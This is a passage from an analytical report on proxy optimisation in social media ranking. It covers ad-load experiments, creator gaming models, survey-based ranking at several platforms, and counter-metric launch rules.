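Random display doesn't help if the survey scale is too short. Suppose people's true satisfaction with a group of items varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1, and the survey records anything above 5 as 5. True averages of 4, 5 and 6 then become recorded averages of 3.92, 4.60 and 4.92. Satisfaction rises by one point each time, but the recorded average rises by 0.68 and then by only 0.32. This ceiling can flatten a curve but can't make it fall. Asking people which of two items they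 prefer would leave more room to distinguish highly satisfying items.

People who answer a survey may also differ from those who don't, and the difference can change with the score. Suppose half of viewers are pleased with a video, whatever its score. For ordinary videos, 10% of both pleased and displeased viewers answer, so the survey correctly shows that half are pleased. For the highest-scoring videos, 10% of pleased viewers answer but 15% of displeased viewers do, because they are angrier. The survey then shows that only 40% are pleased. Choosing videos at random makes the people who receive the survey comparable but doesn't affect who replies. If each participant rates both high-scoring and low-scoring items, as Milli and colleagues had people do with tweets, a change in respondents can't be mistaken for a change in value.

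A changing mix of topics can also produce a break, as the example with clickbait and ordinary articles showed. Showing items at random doesn't remove this break, because items with very high scores are still more likely to be clickbait, so the analyst has to look at the relation between score and satisfaction within each class. Cattaneo and colleagues warn against the common shortcut of subtracting the effect of topic from both score and satisfaction and plotting what is left. If the relation is curved and topics differ in their typical scores, the plot can have the wrong shape. The analyst should estimate the curve and the differences between topics together.

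Looking within many classes raises the risk of a false alarm. If an analyst tests 20 unrelated topics at the 5% level and none has a break, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to have one. Random display does not reduce this risk. Testing each topic at the 0.25% level brings the overall risk back to about 5%, but detecting a shortfall of 0.2 standard deviations then takes about 370 answers from the tail of each topic, instead of 196. The analyst can instead use one set of answers to search for suspicious topics and a new set to test only those.

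### Experiments with several doses

The most direct test is to vary the optimization pressure. A social network could rank posts for different groups of users from pools of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 candidates, or put different weights on predicted comments, and survey each group about the posts it saw. Using four or more groups would let the network see whether the effect of adding pressure changed as pressure rose, while two groups would show only whether more pressure was better or worse. Such a change wouldn't rule out gaming by creators, since stronger selection would also pick more of the posts they had designed to score well.

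Some of the best experiments that test several levels of a treatment on deployed systems concern advertising. More ads bring in more revenue, a proxy for a service's success, but can make the service worse for its users.

*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with almost 35 million listeners to Pandora, an internet radio service. From June 2014 to April 2016, Pandora randomly assigned listeners to three, four or six commercial breaks an hour, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads per break. In practice, these nine combinations produced only 2.7 to 5.0 ads an hour, because Pandora didn't always have a suitable ad to play.

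Listening fell linearly as the number of ads rose. Each extra ad per hour reduced listening time in the final month by 2.1% and the number of days people listened by 1.9%. For the group with the most ads, a straight line predicts 97.1% of the control group's listening time, which matches the actual figure. Goli and colleagues also tested for a curve by adding a quadratic or logarithmic term, but its effect was small and statistically insignificant. There was no sign of a level at which listening suddenly dropped, although the experiment can't rule one out beyond five ads an hour.

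The same study shows how misleading the data would have been without random assignment. A simple regression on listeners in the control group put the loss of listening time at 3.5% for each extra ad. Controlling for age, zip code and earlier listening raised the estimate to 6.3%, and a more elaborate method that used differences in advertisers' demand raised it to 11.5%. One likely reason is that advertisers limit how often the same person hears an ad. People who listen for many hours use up their available ads and then hear fewer per hour, so hearing few ads per hour was partly a result of long listening rather than a cause of it.

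Duration mattered as well, because the effect grew for more than a year. An experiment lasting a month or two could have underestimated it by a factor of three. In a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users, Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2025) found that the effect on listening also took over a year to settle.

*Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (Rashid and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) describes an experiment at a large Android app store in Asia. For 66 days from September 2023, over five million users saw between one and six ads above their search results. App installs roughly measure whether people found what they wanted.

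| Ads per search | Revenue per user (scaled) | Installs per user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.72 | 3.19 |
| 2 | 41.61 | 3.15 |
| 3 | 44.54 | 3.13 |
| 4 | 46.39 | 3.10 |
| 5 | 49.47 | 3.06 |
| 6 | 51.18 | 3.03 |

Installs fell steadily, with no sudden drop. Revenue kept rising, but the sixth ad added less than a third as much as the second. The later ads therefore seem to lose more installs per unit of revenue, though the margins of error are too wide to say how many more. As the number of ads increased, searches per user rose from 5.14 to 5.31, while the share of people who searched on a given day fell. As in the Bing experiment with poor search results, a count of searches would have made the worse service look better.

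The averages combine searches for which extra ads had very different effects on revenue. Rashid and Yoganarasimhan divided 10,000 common queries into three groups according to how often users in the control group installed the advertised app. Extra ads reduced installs by similar proportions in all three groups. They raised revenue sharply in the group with the highest install rate, but not in the group with the lowest, where showing three or four ads reduced it. Revenue may have fallen there because the extra ads drew attention away from the top one.

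Noise is unlikely to explain this contrast, since chance would have narrowed the gap between the groups. Some queries would have landed in the lowest group because their ads had bad luck in the control group, which would make the results with extra ads look better by comparison. The opposite would happen in the highest group.

Neither experiment found a break in what users got from the service, but both raised the number of ads over a limited range, and neither changed how a feed ranks posts. Platforms may have little evidence about bigger changes, even though the largest platforms run more than 10,000 experiments a year. Sigerson and colleagues report that teams typically end routine experiments early when the effects are very large, so the long-running ones tend to have modest effects. A relation estimated from those experiments may not hold for a much bigger change.

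## Separating the ranking system's own effect from gaming by creators

Suppose a social network gives more weight to predicted comments, and users then get less value from their feeds. Creators may be posting the same things as before, while the ranking system now promotes different posts, such as quarrels that used to rank too low for most people to see. Or creators may have started provoking quarrels after noticing that quarrels now reach more people.

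The two explanations call for different remedies. If the ranking formula alone is responsible, restoring the old one fixes the feed at once, and policing creators does nothing. If creators have changed what they make, the old formula will be ranking worse content until they change back.

### Splitting the loss

This made-up example gives the average value of a view to the user under each combination of formula and stock.

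| | Old stock of posts | New stock of posts |
|---|---|---|
| Old formula | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| New formula | 0.44 | 0.36 |

The total loss is 0.14. Changing only the formula causes a loss of 0.06, and changing only the stock of posts causes a loss of 0.03. The remaining 0.05 is an interaction, a loss that occurs only when both change. The new formula puts the new quarrelsome posts at the top of the feed, whereas the old one would have left most of them near the bottom.

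Because of the interaction, no single figure measures the formula's share of the loss. Introducing the new formula lowers value by 0.06 while the stock is still old, but removing it once creators have adapted raises value by 0.11, from 0.36 to 0.47. The second figure matters more for a network deciding what to do now. Keeping the new formula and somehow restoring the old stock would raise value only to 0.44.

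A loss that comes through creators can be extremal rather than adversarial Goodhart. A cook who notices that longer videos do well may make longer ones without deceiving anybody. If the videos become so long that viewers get bored, the failure is extremal, even though the ranking system has not changed. Deception means misleading users or the platform about what an item contains, who made it or how people reacted to it. A platform can forbid deception, but to fix a loss caused by honest adaptation, it usually has to change what it rewards.

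### What models of creators predict

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who compete for recommendations. Each creator makes one item and chooses how much quality and how much gaming to put into it. Both raise engagement, and gaming does so more cheaply, but users like quality and dislike gaming. The platform shows each user the most engaging item among those the user would rather see than nothing. Being shown is worth 1 to the creator, who also pays the cost of making the item.

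In one of their examples, an item with quality q and gaming g has:

Engagement = q + g  
Value to the user = q − g/t + α  
Cost to the creator = q + γg

Here t is the user's tolerance for gaming, α is the value of an item made with no effort, and γ is the cost of gaming, which is less than 1. If t and α are both 1, a creator can add one unit of gaming to an item of zero quality before it becomes worthless to the user. Each further unit of gaming requires another unit of quality to keep the user, so the items with the most gaming also have the most quality. Immorlica and colleagues prove that this holds whenever all users have the same tolerance and the cost of gaming is above zero.

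Users may gain nothing from that quality. If gaming takes no effort, creators add more of it until their items have zero value to users. If the platform picked at random from acceptable items, creators would have no reason to make an effort, and users would get a value of α, or 1. With identical users and a positive α, ranking by engagement is always worse for users than picking at random. When users differ in tolerance, either method can be better for them.

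Making gaming harder can also lower quality. Suppose t is 1 and α is 0, so an item of quality q that only just keeps the user contains an equal amount of gaming and takes (1 + γ)q units of effort to make. No creator will put in more than 1 unit, so quality can't exceed 1/(1 + γ). That limit is 1 when gaming takes no effort and 0.67 when γ is 0.5. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms might therefore improve quality by publishing their formulas, because creators would waste less effort working out how to game them.

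This advice depends on users being able to refuse items that would leave them worse off. Readers can't tell that a headline is misleading until they have clicked, so its publisher has much less reason to add quality. The paper's clickbait example assumes instead that disappointed users quit the platform, which is a weak check on any one publisher.

The paper also tests the predicted link between gaming and quality on survey data from 1,730 Twitter users. It measures gaming by how angry a tweet's author seemed and quality by the number of favorites. The rank correlation between the two was 0.13 in the ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. But favorites are a form of engagement, so angry tweets may have attracted more of them without being better.

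Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, reach a different conclusion about gaming. In their model, two producers compete for one user's attention, and one of them has the more valuable item. Effort can make a click or a like more likely but can't change an item's value. The platform has to weight several kinds of behavior, which differ in three ways:

- how much more often the user does it for the better item (value-faithfulness);
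- how noisy the platform's predictions of it are (variance);
- how much it costs producers to manipulate (strategy-robustness).

The best weights for the user are proportional to each behavior's value-faithfulness divided by its variance. Suppose shares have a value-faithfulness of 2 and a variance of 4, while likes score 1 on both. Likes should then get twice the weight of shares, even though a share is the better sign of value.

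How hard a behavior is to manipulate, its strategy-robustness, doesn't affect which weights are best for the user. Manipulation is equally hard for both producers, so they make the same effort, and the better item is as likely to win as before. Only the producers lose, because their effort puts neither of them ahead, so the platform should favor behaviors that are hard to manipulate for their sake. This result assumes the producers are symmetric. If only one of them is willing to beg for comments, their efforts no longer cancel out.

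The two models reach different conclusions about harm to users because only Immorlica and colleagues assume that gaming makes the item worse. That assumption fits a post written to enrage people. The model by Milli, Pierson and Garg better fits a harmless post whose author asks everyone to comment with a full stop.

Competition can also leave users badly served without any gaming. In a simulation with five creators and five users, *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (2024) found that creators crowded around a user with mainstream tastes, while two users with less common tastes got nothing that suited them. Halving the reward for serving the mainstream user drew creators towards the other two. The harm may be limited if the ranking tracks relevance. *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023)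 proves that the share of user welfare lost to competition then stays below a small constant, which depends on how many items the platform recommends and how random users' choices are.

### Why ordinary A/B tests miss creators' responses

An ordinary A/B test assigns users at random to the old or the new formula, but both groups see posts from the same creators. If only 1% of users get the new formula, it barely changes any creator's audience, so creators have little reason to adapt. A test before launch would therefore compare 0.50 with 0.44 and measure a loss of 0.06. If the network launched the formula and kept a small group on the old one, that group would still see the new stock, so the test would compare 0.47 with 0.36 and measure a loss of 0.11. Neither test would measure the full loss of 0.14, from 0.50 to 0.36.

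Measuring a ranking formula's effect on one creator requires using it for everyone who might see that creator's posts. A platform can't do this for many creators at once, because they share viewers. *A/B Testing for Recommender Systems in a Two-sided Marketplace* (Nandy, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) describes a partial solution developed at LinkedIn. The system assigns creators to formulas and ranks each viewer's candidate items under both formulas. It then places each creator's items as close as possible to where that creator's formula would put them, choosing at random when two items tie for a position.

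When an experiment assigns only creators to conditions, those creators still compete for the same space. Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak (2026), in *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?*, make this point about an experiment that raised the ranking scores of some Twitter users' posts. Raising every score equally would not have changed the order of posts, so the gain for a few creators doesn't show what would happen if everyone received the boost.

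### Designs that separate ranking from supply

To isolate the effect of ranking, a network can save the candidate posts from just before the change, rank them with each formula and survey users about the results. In the example, this comparison gives 0.50 and 0.44.

Milli and colleagues did something similar with links shared on Facebook in 2017. For each month, they took the links with at least 100,000 views and ranked them in three ways: with Facebook's weights, with weights based only on value-faithfulness, and with weights that also allowed for noise. Ranking with the third set gave users the most value, the least misinformation and the highest-quality websites. They inferred value from how closely each reaction correlated with "love", so the gain in value partly reflects that choice. The results for misinformation and website quality are more independent evidence. But publishers had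 made these links under Facebook's existing weights, so we can't tell from this exercise what they would have made under different ones.

To isolate the change in supply, the network can compare posts from before and after the new formula. It should draw both samples from everything people uploaded, rank them with the old formula and have users rate the top posts without knowing when they were made. This gives the 0.50 and 0.47 in the example. An election may also make posts angrier, so creators in a country that still has the old formula could serve as a comparison group, provided the same events affect them.

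Comparing feeds instead of uploads would confuse creators' responses with the ranking system's own learning. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment that slightly raised the scores of sleep-reminder videos for some users late at night. As the system kept learning from these users' reactions, the mix of videos in their feeds changed, and the change lasted. Creators probably didn't cause it, because the experiment changed the scores for only some viewers.

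The timing of an announcement can also help separate the two effects. If the network changes its formula without telling anyone, the first day's drop in value, from 0.50 to 0.44, comes from ranking alone. Value then falls further as creators adapt. Retraining may also lower it during those weeks, so the network would have to freeze the model for at least some users. Alternatively, the network could announce the change several weeks early. The old formula would then rank new posts from creators who had already adapted, a combination with a value of 0.47. But many creators might wait until the rewards begin, so this test could understate their response.

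The most complete design randomly divides creators and users into two markets, one for each formula. Users see only posts by creators in their own market, so creators in the new formula's market experience it as if it had launched everywhere. Comparing the markets gives the figures 0.50 and 0.36. If a small random group of users in each market gets the other market's formula, the experiment also gives the other two figures.

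In *The Price of Isolation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how such a division affects viewing at Snap, the company behind Snapchat. They used the same ranking policy for two groups of viewers, but one group could see new or little-seen posts from only 10% of creators and the other from 70%. The first group spent 12.3% less time on these posts and finished 19.0% fewer stories. The effects on the whole feed were about a tenth as large.

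If both markets are equally small, most of this loss cancels out when the network compares them. But a smaller pool also weakens optimization pressure, which could hide an extremal failure. In the earlier regime-change example, the highest-scoring of 100 posts was worth far more than the highest-scoring of 1,000. So a market with a tenth of the creators might look healthy when the full platform would not. Larger markets reduce this danger but leave little room for other experiments. Shen and colleagues estimate that each market would need 47% of creators and viewers to keep the loss of viewing time to 5%. No division into two markets could keep the loss of completed stories that low.

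A test of this kind also has to measure what creators post. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) reports live tests that assigned users and creators together. The main measure for creators was the number active each day, which could rise even if their posts got worse.

### Honest adaptation

Experiments have mostly measured how much people post. In the Twitter experiment on 4.9 million users, the company boosted some people's posts for two weeks. Most people hardly responded. On average, each additional like, reply or retweet led to 8.4 more seconds on the site over the following two weeks, but the most responsive 1% each spent over two minutes more. Mummalaneni and colleagues found that extra engagement also led people to write more tweets. A small, responsive group could therefore change the stock of posts even if the average creator behaves as before.

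Creators also respond to losing an audience. In the Snap study, creators in the smaller markets received 32% and 46% less viewing time on their new posts than creators with a large audience, and they submitted 2.4% and 3.6% fewer posts.

What people watch can also affect what they make. *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues) reports an experiment on a large video platform in January 2021. For some users, the platform stopped recommending a random 15% of its most popular creators. These users watched 1.34% less but uploaded 2.71% more videos, perhaps because the competition seemed less daunting. A user-level test could detect this response because the same people were watching and uploading. It would not have detected creators' responses to changes in their own audience.

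Evidence that creators changed the content of their posts is weaker. *Choosing the Right Weights* quotes an internal Facebook document saying that European political parties felt strongly that the 2018 ranking change had "forced them to skew negative" and led them towards more extreme policies. The Polish party said its own posts had become more negative, which is a change in what creators supply. BuzzFeed's complaint was first about which posts the ranking promoted, but its chief executive also warned that the ranking would encourage publishers to make more divisive posts.

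Researchers could check the parties' claim by comparing all of a party's posts from before and after the change, then ranking both sets with the old formula. Even if the claim is true, an angry post about a rival's policy may be sincere. Treating it as gaming would punish political speech and leave the reward for anger in place.

Facebook sometimes wanted creators to adapt to its ranking system. According to Merrill and Oremus, it gave very high weights to new features it hoped people would use, and live video could count up to 600 times as much as other posts. This weighting, according to an internal document, caused several low-quality videos to spread rapidly.

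Creators respond to what they believe a ranking formula rewards, even if they are wrong. Shim and Jhaver (2026), in *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?*, cite research in which some creators asked for replies because they thought comments would spread their posts, and others made more provocative content because they thought the algorithm favored it. If a platform stops rewarding comments, creators may therefore keep asking for them until they learn of the change.

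### Deception and generated content

The one-character comments on Facebook show how easily people can fake a signal. If 100 friends each typed a full stop, they could give a post the equivalent of 1,500 likes. The comments did readers little direct harm, but they could lift a post above better ones. Facebook could stop counting them and lose almost no useful information.

Other cases combine deception with ordinary optimization. In 2019 Facebook found that people outside the United States, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. Cunningham and colleagues report that the people running them mainly copied posts that had already drawn high engagement. Readers might reasonably have felt deceived about who ran the pages, but they could have enjoyed a copied post as much as the original.

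Copying past successes also fills the pool of available posts with high-scoring ones, so the ranking system chooses from posts that people have already selected for engagement. Checking who runs a page would expose the deception but wouldn't prevent this prior selection, because an honest local page could copy successful posts with their authors' permission and shift the pool just as far toward the highest scores.

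Generative AI makes that kind of selection much easier. A creator could generate 1,000 versions of a post, use a model to predict their scores and publish only the one with the highest predicted score. If the versions varied as much as the posts in the regime-change example, the published one would be worth −0.08 on average, compared with 0.89 if the creator had generated only 100. The creator wouldn't need to deceive anyone, and labeling the post as AI-made wouldn't change its value. If most creators worked this way, even a chronological feed would be mostly posts from the tail, and restoring an old ranking formula would recover much less of the loss.

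## Ranking by what users say they value

A platform can't tell from engagement alone whether people are glad to have seen a post, so many now ask them. In an item-level survey, the platform asks a sample of users about one item they have just seen. At the workshop that led to the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, staff from five of the seven platforms said they already used such surveys.

### From a few answers to every score

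Surveys reach too few people to rank a feed directly, so platforms train models to predict what everyone else would have answered. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how the company does this for Facebook's short videos:

1. The system picks some viewing sessions at random and asks how well a video matches the person's interests, on a scale from 1 to 5.
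2. Analysts weight the answers to allow for the fact that some kinds of people reply less often than others.
3. Engineers reduce each answer to a yes or a no and train a small model to predict it. The model's inputs include the main ranking system's existing predictions of what the viewer will do.
4. The model predicts an answer for each viewer and candidate video, and the system includes this prediction in the ranking score.

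Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, give TikTok's version of the last step as a sum:

Score = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + wₖPₖ + other terms

Each P is the predicted probability of one survey answer, such as "I don't like it", and each w is that answer's weight. The other terms cover likes, follows and so on.

Suppose an app is ranking two videos for one viewer. A compilation of pranks has an engagement score of 0.30 and a predicted 20% chance that the viewer would say in a survey that it was worth their time. A lesson on bicycle repair has an engagement score of 0.24 and a predicted 60% chance. On engagement alone, the pranks come first. If the app multiplies each predicted chance by a weight of 0.2 and adds it to the engagement score, the pranks score 0.30 + 0.04 = 0.34 and the lesson scores 0.24 + 0.12 = 0.36, so the lesson moves ahead. With any weight below 0.15, the pranks would stay first.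 A platform can therefore truthfully say that it uses surveys in ranking even if they hardly ever change what people see.

In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese video company Kuaishou use questionnaire answers only during training. One part of their model learns from the answers, and the main part learns to prefer videos that viewers called satisfying over those they didn't. They keep the two parts partly separate because clicks and viewing times vastly outnumber questionnaire answers and would otherwise overwhelm them.

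### Results from live feeds

In 2020 Facebook ranked political content partly by predicting how users would answer a "worth your time" survey. Over a 15-day test, views of misinformation fell by 12%, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The survey didn't ask about accuracy, so the result suggests that users tended to find false posts less worthwhile.

Facebook also built a model to predict dislikes, using signals such as clicks on the small cross in the corner of a post. People use negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. When Facebook used the model in ranking, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and ratings of whether posts led to useful political discussions rose by 4.3%. Viral inflammatory content became 8–10% less common. These results, from a 2022 document, are fairly convincing because the survey questions were independent of the clicks the model had learned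 from.

Meta's more recent test of its short-video model, on over 10 million users, is harder to interpret because the survey ratings apparently came from the same question that the model had learned to predict. High ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.8%. Total engagement also rose by 5.2%, so users evidently didn't ignore the videos they were supposed to value more.

Li and colleagues tested their system for seven days on 5.1% of traffic in two parts of a short-video service. Satisfied answers rose by 0.9% in one part and 0.5% in the other, while dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Watch time rose by about 0.5% in both. According to Yu and colleagues, TikTok users reported 1.75% fewer videos and disliked 2.57% fewer after the company launched its survey model. Reports and dislikes are better checks than the survey itself, because users can report or dislike a video whether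 or not they receive a questionnaire.

In early 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers helps retention. Some evidence now exists, but the effects are tiny. In the test by Li and colleagues, a seven-day retention measure rose by 0.04%, and an improved version of TikTok's survey model raised long-term retention by 0.01%.

YouTube said in 2021 that it used star ratings from some viewers to predict ratings for everyone, and that it kept some answers out of training to check the predictions. Its help page still lists satisfaction surveys among its main signals, but their weight is hard to know. Todd Beaupré, who directs growth and discovery at YouTube, said in a September 2026 interview that the weight on each signal varies between people and for the same person over time, according to PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their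 feed, YouTube director says*. He gave no supporting data. Since March 2026 YouTube has also asked viewers to rate videos as "AI slop", according to Digital Watch's *YouTube enlists users to rate videos as AI slop*. This question targets one class of items, much as Facebook's clickbait filter did.

Pinterest asks raters about visual quality. According to a summary on thenote.app, the company collected several ratings for each of 5,000 images and trained a model to rank images by quality. Using several ratings evens out individual raters' whims but also hides real differences in taste. Pinterest's stated reason for not relying on engagement, quoted in Social Media Today, is that engagement can favor the "car crash we can't look away from".

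### Choosing the question

A survey's usefulness can depend on which question it asks. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues compared three survey questions on a large social media platform in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. They collected nearly 200,000 answers and tested whether each question helped predict whether a person would return to watch videos the next day.

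| Survey answer added to the model | Correct predictions, all users | Correct predictions, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| How likely are you to return for more posts like this? | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Was this video worth your time? | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Does this video match your interests? | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. In a 14-day test, a ranking that used predicted answers to this question raised sessions per user by 0.03% and cut "not interested" feedback by 2.6%. The Meta researchers acknowledge that neither result establishes longer-term value to users.

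A survey question that predicts retention well may not be the best measure of value. Asked how likely they are to return, someone who can't stop watching late at night may truthfully answer "very likely" but wish they could stop. A person who has just learned to fix a bicycle may answer "unlikely" because the bicycle is now fixed. A company that picks the question that best predicts whether people return is using stated preference as a proxy for its own goal of retention.

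Workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that they often got significantly different answers depending on whether they asked if a post made the user angry or if it would make people angry. The participants also found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube once addressed this by offering mostly superlatives as answer choices, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

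Reducing the answers to yes or no loses more information. Suppose a platform counts ratings of 4 and 5 as yes. A video that everyone rates 4 then gets a perfect score, while one that 90% of people rate 5 and 10% rate 1 gets only 90%, although its average rating is 4.6. Ranking by this score favors videos that nobody dislikes over videos that most people love. A personalized model reduces this problem if it can predict who will be in the 10%.

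### Who answers, and about what

TikTok tries to correct for differences in who answers its surveys. Yu and colleagues train a second model to predict the probability that a person will answer, then weight each answer by one over that probability. If keen users answer 10% of the time and reluctant users 2%, an answer from a reluctant user counts five times as much. The correction improved predictions for people who seldom answer, but it can only allow for differences the model can detect.

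Yu and colleagues also note that some people may answer at random, which distorts the results most when the thing being measured is rare. Suppose 1% of viewers find one video inappropriate and 2% find another inappropriate, but a tenth of respondents tap yes or no at random. The survey will then show rates of 5.9% and 6.8%, so the second video will look only about 15% worse than the first, even though its true rate is twice as high.

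Rare items receive few questionnaire answers. Li and colleagues report that questionnaires appear on about 0.5% of video views and that people click on fewer than 2% of them. This yields fewer than one answer per 10,000 views, so a video with 50,000 views would typically get fewer than five. Getting the 196 answers needed to detect a shortfall in the earlier example would take about two million views of top-scoring videos.

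The model therefore has to predict answers about unusual videos from what people said about common ones. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that a survey model's performance varied by subject, such as cats or politics, and that they might have to collect extra answers where it did badly. The timing of the survey can also leave some reactions out. The questionnaire that Li and colleagues used appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or half the video, so people who leave in disgust after three seconds are unlikely to see it. Bakhshi and colleagues surveyed people about skipped videos too.

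### The predicted answer as a proxy

One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically have a correlation of about 0.2 with the answers people give. Strong selection can make even a signal this weak useful. If predictions and answers are both normally distributed, the top 1% of items by prediction average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean prediction. Their actual answers would then average 0.2 × 2.67, or 0.53 standard deviations above the mean. The correlation is low partly because one tap on a scale is a noisy measure of how satisfied someone is.

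That calculation assumes the relation between predicted and actual answers stays the same for the items with the highest predictions. But a predicted answer is itself a proxy, and ranking by it favors those items, including ones the model has overrated. The risk is greater when the model relies on predicted engagement, because it may then repeat the mistakes the survey was meant to correct.

Beaupré gave the example of a viewer who keeps watching because they expect a payoff that never comes. Suppose the share of people who call a video worth their time is 30% plus 10 points for each minute they are expected to watch, up to five minutes. Beyond that, the share falls by 10 points a minute, because the videos people watch longest are mostly ones that keep them waiting for a payoff. Nearly all the survey answers are about videos with expected watch times under five minutes, so the model learns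 only that the share rises with expected watch time.

The engagement score is a tenth of the expected minutes, and the app gives the predicted answer a weight of 2:

| Expected viewing | Engagement score | Predicted satisfaction | True satisfaction | Score with prediction | Score with true satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.5 | 80% | 80% | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 7 minutes | 0.7 | 100% | 60% | 2.7 | 1.9 |

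The five-minute video would rank higher with the true figures, but with the predicted ones, the survey term widens the worse video's lead from 0.2 to 0.6.

Some models can't learn that satisfaction rises with expected viewing and then falls, even with enough data. Bakhshi and colleagues use logistic regression, in which raising one input while holding the rest fixed always moves the prediction in the same direction. Such a model can't represent the fall unless engineers add a term that lets the prediction change direction. This is Manheim and Garrabrant's first form of extremal Goodhart, in which the rule is too simple for the range where the system uses it.

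Bakhshi and colleagues limit the damage, however, by capping the boost. Every video with a predicted probability above 0.76 gets the same boost, so a video at 0.99 gains no more than one at 0.80. Videos below 0.38 are penalized more the lower their probability, and those in between are unchanged. The cap removes the incentive to select for the most extreme positive predictions, though the system can still boost videos that don't deserve it.

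Checking predictions against survey answers kept out of training, as YouTube does, is a good test of ordinary predictions. But a random sample of those answers would contain few about the videos with the highest predicted scores. To find out whether the predictions stop tracking value for those videos, a platform would have to survey viewers specifically about the videos that the new ranking promotes, preferably with a different question.

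### Feeds ranked by chosen values

A platform can also ask people what they want their feed to be like in general. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this with the 19 basic values that Epstein and colleagues used to study X. A language model rates how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the system multiplies each rating by the weight for that value and adds up the results.

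For example, a user might give caring a weight of 1 and wealth a weight of −0.5. A post about a charity auction that rates 5 for caring and 2 for wealth scores 5 − 1 = 4. A boast about a new car that rates 6 for wealth and 0 for caring scores −3.

In the first of two experiments, 141 people compared pairs of unlabeled feeds made from posts in their own X feeds, one in X's order and one ranked by a value that mattered to them. They identified the value-ranked feed 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the second, 250 people chose how much weight to give each value. Those who adjusted a single value recognized their feed 72.6% of the time, but those who adjusted several recognized theirs only 61.5% of the time.

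When people could adjust all 19 values, the order of their feeds correlated with X's order at 0.06. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take this as a sign that current ranking doesn't reflect the values people want to see. But a random shuffle would also have a correlation near zero, so the figure shows only that the two orders differ. The experiments tested whether people could recognize a feed, not whether they would be happier using it for a month.

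A value score may also stop tracking what users want at its highest levels. It measures how strongly a post expresses a value, so the post that scores highest for caring may be a sermon, when the user would rather read that a friend has recovered from an operation. In the second experiment, re-ranking strengthened the expression of all 19 values overall, because it promoted value-laden posts in general. Nobody has tested whether people's satisfaction rises steadily with these scores.

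### Objections to stated preferences

When asked what they want, people may say what they think they should want. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) illustrates how hard it is to separate what people want from what they think they should want.

Twenty Americans aged 19 to 24 spent one minute with a mock feed of eight posts, then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to what they would like in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources but didn't engage significantly more with such posts.

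The study can't show how common this gap is, because Kim and colleagues excluded four people who didn't have one. They also defined the gap broadly, counting anyone who engaged with low-quality news in the mock feed and then gave that kind of content one coin or less. An even split would have given each post only 1.25 coins.

The same participants then arranged posts for a fictional person, a task Kim and colleagues chose partly to reduce the pressure to look good. The resulting feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement even less than random feeds did, and participants found them more satisfying. But choosing for somebody else can lead people to pick what they think others should read, and people may well prefer a feed they have just made themselves.

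People are less prone to wishful thinking when asked about a video they have just watched than when asked about their ideal feed. The live tests also provide some evidence that the ratings were sincere. If people had only pretended to value the videos they rated highly, showing them more of those videos should have reduced engagement, but engagement rose at Meta and in the test by Li and colleagues. This evidence is limited because Meta's survey model uses predicted engagement as an input and may have favored engaging videos for that reason.

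People can also be sincerely satisfied by something false. YouTube acknowledges that someone may report being very satisfied by videos claiming that the Earth is flat. Its surveys found that only a very small share of viewers find such borderline content satisfying, but a personalized model is good at finding those viewers, and more accurate predictions would make this problem worse. YouTube therefore lets human evaluators' judgments of accuracy and harm overrule the surveys, so it isn't relying on viewers' own idea of value in these cases.

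People may also ask for feeds that agree with them. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by stated preference, most of the improvement came from removing the other side's tweets. In Kim and colleagues' study, the feeds were about as politically mixed as the engagement ranking, but participants chose from only 15 posts, which the researchers had selected to cover both sides.

Ratings of single items also don't measure how users feel about a whole session. A viewer might honestly rate each of 60 short videos as worth their time and still regret the two hours spent watching them. Some platforms ask about the whole session instead, but Cunningham and colleagues report that most ranking changes move people's overall satisfaction too little for an experiment to detect reliably.

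## Counter-metrics and long-running holdouts

A platform can also keep its proxy but reject changes that raise it while doing too much harm elsewhere. It tracks counter-metrics, which are additional measures meant to reveal that harm. A change launches only if the proxy rises and each named harm stays within a limit.

Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe the rule at the music service Spotify, which uses four kinds of metric:

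- At least one success metric must improve significantly.
- No guardrail metric may fall by more than a chosen margin.
- No deterioration metric may get significantly worse. All success and guardrail metrics also count as deterioration metrics.
- Quality metrics check the experiment itself, for example whether the two groups have the intended sizes.

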